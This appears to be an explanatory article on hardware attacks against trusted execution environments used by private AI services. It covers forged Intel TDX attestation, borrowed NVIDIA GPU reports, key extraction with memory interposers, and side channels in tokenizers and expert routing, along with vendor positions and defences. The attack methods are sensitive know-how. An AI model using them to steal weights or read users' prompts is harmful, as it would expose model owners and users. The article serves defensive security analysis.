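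That computer runs whatever code the attacker chooses. It has no output gate, egress cap or log, and the attacker can copy the decrypted weights to a disk. If users' software accepts the same kind of report, the attacker can read their prompts too. Auditing the approved code doesn't prevent this, because that computer isn't running it. In one demonstration described in the forum post, a forged TDX report containing meaningless measurements passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

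Checking the GPU as well does not necessarily help. Chuang and colleagues passed off a genuine NVIDIA attestation report from a GPU in another computer as their own. Normally, the attested software in the virtual machine confirms that the GPU is attached to it, but that confirmation can't be trusted if the processor's report is forged. They used this against two applications built on dstack, the component shared by several private AI services. One of them, an interface to a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

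The stolen attestation key can come from a machine outside the service. Suppose a model owner runs 1,000 servers in a guarded building, but the key server accepts a report from any up-to-date Intel processor. An attacker can buy a similar server, extract its attestation key at home and use it to request the weights without entering the guarded building.

Sharing a secret among many machines makes this worse. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private contracts in SGX enclaves, gives all its validators the same master key. Chuang and colleagues attacked one node and obtained the key that protected the whole network. Encrypted model weights have the same weakness if every server uses the same key to decrypt them.

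### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD say that their products do not promise to prevent these attacks. Intel cites a 2021 paper in which it said that, against an attacker with physical access, its server memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel did not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public record of a security flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM, and it kept the same position after TEE.fail. According to the forum post, AMD takes the same view and plans no firmware updates.

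The researchers reply that customers use TEEs as if they protected against physical attacks. Chuang and colleagues note that vendors expect the data centre operator to provide physical security, but many applications use TEEs so that customers don't have to trust the operator. Some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid attestation report join from any location. Researchers at KU Leuven add that a maintenance worker or a government agency could access a server in a professional data centre, and that the attack would leave no trace.

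Both sides describe the technology accurately and disagree mostly about who should close the gap in its protection. The vendors stated the technology's limits in technical documents, but a service that advertises that "even the operator cannot read your data" promises more than the chip maker did. Such a service should say which physical attacks its promise excludes and who guards the machines.

RAND's security levels suggest how far a TEE can be relied on alone. An insider with a $1,000 device resembles the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. At SL4, confidential computing is one of several measures, and the draft standard for SL5 also physically isolates the most sensitive weights. At both of these higher levels, memory encryption supplements control over who can touch the hardware rather than replacing it.

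### Matching defences to leaks

**Reads that do not depend on the data.** The safest way to look something up is to read the entire table every time. This is slow for a large table, so both Hornetz and colleagues and *OTRO* use oblivious memory, which moves and re-reads data so that the sequence of locations doesn't reveal which item the program looked up. In the square-root version that *OTRO* uses, the work per lookup grows roughly with the square root of the table's size. A table of 100,000 entries needs hundreds of reads per lookup instead of 100,000, but it must also be reshuffled occasionally. Hornetz and colleagues call the overhead of their tokenizer acceptable.

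The tokenizer is only one of the steps in the table above. The operator can close the leak that Jo and colleagues found by reading all the weights instead of skipping inactive neurons. They cite a test in which skipping these neurons saved 32% of the computation for one model, so turning off this optimisation would require about 47% more computation.

The number of tokens sent to each expert needs to be padded. *CipherGenome* added dummy tokens so that every expert in a layer received as many as the busiest one. This took 1.38 times as many slots and cut the classifier's accuracy from 54.9% to 8.9%. Removing the leak completely took 2.71 times the resources used without padding. These figures would differ for a language model in a TEE, but its operator would also have to choose between accepting a small leak and using much more computing to remove it.

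Software can't fix deterministic memory encryption. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine, so they expect attacks that exploit this encryption to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Intel's newer processors have an optional integrity mode that can help against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory accesses. Intel doesn't claim the mode helps against WireTap, which only reads memory traffic.

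**Location checks.** A key server can accept only processors on a list of machines in known, guarded buildings. An attacker who extracts a key from a server at home then gains nothing, because that server is not on the list. Intel says platform owners can use the certificates they hold to show which machines they control. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have started using location checks or lists of approved processors since learning of the researchers' attack.

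These checks depend on whoever keeps the list, and a machine can be moved after approval. The key server should therefore require a recent check and remove any server from the list once it leaves the building for repair or resale. Encrypting each site's copy of the weights under a different key would also limit what one forged report could unlock.

**Physical security.** A technician at an approved site could still extract a key from an approved server by fitting an interposer, which means removing a memory module. The operator therefore has to control who can open the machines, have a second person present, and watch for unexplained shutdowns. Inspecting the server afterwards may not be enough, because the attacker can take the interposer away and keep the key.
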